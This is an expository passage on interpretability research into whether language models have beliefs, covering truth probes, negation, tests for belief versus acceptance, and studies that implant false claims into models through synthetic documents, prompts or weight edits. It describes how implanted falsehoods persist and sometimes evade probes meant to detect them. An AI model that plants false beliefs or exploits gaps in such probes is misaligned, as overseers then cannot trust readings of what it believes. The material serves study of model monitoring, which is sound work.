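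Even after this training, the attention heads used to report natural values only partly overlapped with those used to report overwritten ones. Disabling the heads most important for natural values also badly impaired reports of overwritten values, but the reverse effect was weaker. A mechanism for detecting injections may therefore be only part of what a model needs to report a state it produced itself.

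A belief also has more structure than a concept. Suppose we inject the concept "rain" into the model that packed the umbrella, and it correctly reports a thought about rain. The model may believe that it will rain, believe that it will stay dry, or have no view. To report a belief, the model would have to say what it takes to be true about rain.

An experimenter might change the belief itself by altering the activations so that the model expects rain even though the text forecasts dry weather. If the model then answered "yes" to "Do you believe it will rain?", its report would be accurate, grounded and internal. But the model could have reached that answer by the transparency method, considering only whether it will rain, without representing its own belief. Even a model that represented its beliefs might not report them sincerely.

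## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

An observer who doubts a model's report can ignore it and look for the belief in the model's activations. Davidson's interpreter can't do this, because she works only from what a speaker says and does in surroundings she can see. But Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives its interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, his life history, and how he would behave in circumstances that never arise.

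### Lewis's interpreter

Lewis's interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires, and what his sentences mean. Lewis didn't intend this as a practical method, since nobody could know so much about a person. He wanted to understand how physical facts determine facts about the mind, and proposed six principles that connect them:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he should, given his evidence and training |
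| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and his conversation partners try to speak truly and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

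Like Grandy's principle of humanity, Lewis's version of charity attributes to Karl the mistakes that we would have made in his place.

Unlike Davidson, Lewis would first infer Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating speech as just one kind of behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. He thought Davidson relied too much on language and neglected the requirement that beliefs make sense of actions. This was a fair criticism of Davidson's early method, but Davidson's later theory, which starts from preferences, largely addresses it.

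None of the six principles describes what a belief looks like in the brain. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, explains the role of internal states using the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number because of what that state normally does in calculators of that type. In a defective calculator, that state may not have its usual effects, but we would still say the number is stored. Similarly, if a certain brain state normally plays the role of believing that one is a fool, Karl has that belief when he is in that state, even if he doesn't behave accordingly.

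An observer might want to look inside a language model partly because its internal states can help her interpret cases in which its behaviour is missing or misleading. To use a state this way, she first has to learn what it normally does, which requires many ordinary cases.

### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to computers. His interpreter starts from the algorithm a system is running, its weights and activations, its inputs and outputs, and relevant facts about its environment. For a language model, researchers can record most of this. Davidson would have replied that we can't tell from a program what its symbols are about, and Chalmers agrees that we also need a theory connecting computational states to beliefs and desires. Philosophers have only partial theories of this kind. In most of them, what a state represents depends on the information it carries,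 how the system uses it, or both.

Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which a second system keeps a running record of the first one's attitudes. For the model that packed the umbrella, part of the log might be:

- Goal: stay dry.
- Judgement, with a degree of belief of 0.8: it will rain.
- Action: pack the umbrella.

No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it will rain arguably also believes endless trivial consequences, such as that it will rain or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others, so that a reader could learn why the model took an umbrella, for example, without asking it.

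Finding a concept in a model is much easier than finding a whole thought, but a concept alone, such as the injected concept of rain, doesn't show what the model takes to be true. Even when we know which proposition the model is representing, we still need to know whether it believes the proposition, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues took a step towards reading propositions from a model's activations. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could recover, for example, the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The method worked in a small artificial world with a fixed list of possible facts, so it is still far from a general thought log.

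### How a truth probe works

Most attempts to read beliefs have the simpler aim of finding out whether a model represents a given statement as true. Researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, and record its activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. They then train a probe to predict whether each statement is true from these activations alone.

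Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

Pr(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights the probe learns. To calculate w · (h − μ), we multiply each weight by how far the matching activation is from its average and add up the results. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction makes the probe more confident that the statement is true.

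The main model in that study has 4,096 activations at each layer, but suppose a model had only two:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 4 | 1 | True |
| Lima is in Peru | 5 | 3 | True |
| Paris is in Japan | 2 | 1 | False |
| Lima is in Kenya | 1 | 3 | False |

The averages are 3 and 2. The first activation is above average for the true statements and below average for the false ones, while the second depends only on the city. Training might therefore give the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. If "Cairo is in Egypt" produces activations of 4 and 5, its score is 2 × (4 − 3) + 0 × (5 − 2) = 2, and the probe gives it an 88% probability of being true.

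### The problem of negation

A probe can learn something other than truth and still do well on its training examples. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

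In our example, the first activation might really show whether a city and a country belong together. The probe would then classify the true sentence "Paris is not in Japan" as false, because Paris and Japan don't belong together.

Later researchers looked for more general truth directions. Marks and Tegmark found directions that worked across different topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues argued that models have two such directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't.

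Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that whether the probes also worked on negated statements depended on the layer. They scored the probes with a measure similar to Smolin and Wilder's concordance, on which guessing would score 0.5. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on simple statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated ones, so they got nearly all of them backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

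At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction. By layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for more. The early layers seem to register something like whether the city and country match, and the model later computes whether the whole sentence is true.

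Truth is also harder to read when a model has to calculate it. For arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", probes worked only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts became much less reliable as statements required more steps. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes were only about 55% accurate on single tokens in a model's written reasoning and just over 69% accurate on whole sentences. This is a serious limitation because observers would most like to follow a model's beliefs in its written reasoning.

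*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why probes succeed in some cases and fail in others. It compares probes across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as several kinds of lying. A probe trained on one of these often did badly on another, but a probe trained on all of them did well. Models therefore seem to have some general truth directions and others that apply only to particular subjects. Changing activations along the narrower directions affected the models' behavior more than changing them along the general ones.

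### Four requirements for a belief

Even a probe that works on negated statements may not be reading beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a belief.

The first is accuracy, which means that when we ask about things a model should know, the representation should usually mark true statements as true. This is a form of charity, and most researchers start with it, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe is tracking what the model believes or what is true. Suppose a model has true beliefs about 90 of 100 statements and false beliefs about the other ten. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would mark only 90 of the statements correctly, so a probe that marked all 100 correctly would be wrong about the model's beliefs in ten cases.

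Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing settled facts that the model almost certainly knows. But for these facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detects common opinion would do well on these facts but fail on a popular misconception that the model doesn't share. Adding popular misconceptions to the training data would help, but nobody can list every property that might coincide with truth.

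Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If a model strongly believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities the model assigns to "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, because common opinion is also fairly coherent.

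Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons. If we needed a new probe for every subject, we could train it only where we already knew the answers, so we could never use it to find out what a model believes about an open question. Beliefs stored differently for each subject might still be beliefs, but we would have trouble finding them.

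The last requirement, use, is that the representation affects what the model does in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model whose goal is to stay dry as it leaves the house in the rain, and which can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter changes its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then takes the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. In more complex cases, it is hard to know what to expect, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief very differently.

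Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were especially good for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some undemanding philosophical accounts.

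This is good evidence that models have something like beliefs that we can partly read. Moderate coherence is more of a problem for measuring degrees of belief. If the readings for a statement and its negation don't add up to about 1, we can't assume that either reading is the model's actual degree of belief.

There is also evidence that these internal states can differ from what a model knows. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that a model takes back a wrong answer only if its internal state marked the answer as wrong as the model gave it. This state often did not match the model's answers to separate factual questions. Changing the state also changed whether the model took the answer back, so a probe for this state would predict the model's behavior better than a test of its knowledge would.

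### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four requirements without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A builder who doesn't know what a job will cost may plan on the highest estimate without believing it will cost that much.

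Acceptances guide behaviour, occur in every subject, and have to be reasonably consistent with each other. According to Friedman and Duede, we distinguish them from beliefs by looking across different situations. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas an acceptance can change with the stakes. If a friend offers the builder a bet on the final cost, the builder will stop relying on the highest estimate. A probe trained on labelled sentences gives no information about this, so Friedman and Duede think research should begin with behaviour across many kinds of conversation. They borrow a comparison from critics in neuroscience, who have argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

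The best reply is that researchers can also use probes in many situations. An experimenter could give a model the same evidence about a patient several times, vary how harmful a mistake would be, and see whether the probe's reading changes. If the reading changes with the potential harm, the probe is probably detecting an acceptance. If it changes only with the evidence, the probe is more likely to be detecting a belief. Such comparisons can be informative, as in Sturgeon and colleagues' work on role-play, where instructions changed what the models said but hardly changed the probes' readings.

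Much of the argument still holds under this reply, since someone has to design the situations and decide how a belief would behave in them. But the reply shows that the problem is how researchers have used probes so far. A single choice can't distinguish belief from acceptance either, because a builder who accepts the highest estimate will order the same materials as one who believes it.

### Implanting a false belief

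One way to separate belief from truth is to give a model a false belief and see whether different methods can find it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible and concerned recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. Others were subtle technical errors, and some were obviously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

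Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. They wrote persuasive instructions and put the most effective ones in the prompt. They also edited the weights that link a subject to a fact. Finally, they trained the model on a mix of 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages, and the same number of ordinary web pages.

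To test behaviour, they gave the models tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then questioned the models under pressure. They told a model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

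They also used two kinds of probe. They trained the standard probe on ordinary true and false statements, and counted a claim as implanted if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. They used the stricter, adversarial probe to search for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths, including true claims they had implanted in the same way. This test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

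| How the model got the false claim | Acts on it | Keeps it under pressure | Standard probe classifies it as true | Adversarial probe detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, plausible events | Usually | Usually | Usually | Mostly not |
| Documents, subtle errors | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Documents, obvious falsehoods | Less often | Less often | Less often | Yes |
| Prompt | Usually, except obvious falsehoods | Often not | Usually, except obvious falsehoods | Yes |

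Editing the weights worked poorly. The models often picked up one consequence of a claim without the rest.

Behaviour, questioning and probes gave the most consistent results for plausible claims that the models had learned from documents. The models acted on these claims and defended them, and the standard probe classified them as true. Even the adversarial probe missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The results were also broadly consistent in showing that the models held obvious falsehoods less firmly.

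The standard probe's mistakes are the most useful result for measuring belief. The probe had learned to recognise true statements, but it classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. It must have been detecting something that changes with what a model has learned or been told, as a measure of belief should, rather than truth itself.

But the measures disagreed about claims in the prompt. The models acted on these claims and the standard probe classified them as true, yet the models often gave them up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the models never really believed them. Friedman and Duede worried about this kind of case. A model may accept what its instructions say for the length of a task without believing it, and neither the standard probe nor the oven code would distinguish this acceptance from belief.

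However, a model can give up a claim under pressure even if it believed it. Beliefs should respond to evidence, and a model whose only evidence is a prompt has less reason to resist good arguments than one trained on thousands of documents. The questioning therefore measures both whether the model has a belief and how well supported that belief is. A better test of acceptance would change the stakes without giving the model new arguments.

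One of the models trained on documents seems to show the same split. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An observer would attribute the belief to the model based on its calculations but not based on its criticism. The model may have accepted the law for physics problems, or it may hold conflicting beliefs that different questions bring out.

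Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six false claims, then instructed it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning made almost no difference to whether it accepted the claims. In one case, the model mentioned that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still chose 450°F.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to train models to treat claims in a prompt as facts. It used a few hundred training documents per claim, each with the claim stated in the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated challenge the models still gave up the claims more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

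The adversarial probe also needs careful interpretation, because a model can represent two beliefs differently without doubting either. A person might remember astonishing news differently from the capital of France and still believe both. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes and found that it responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to this difference.
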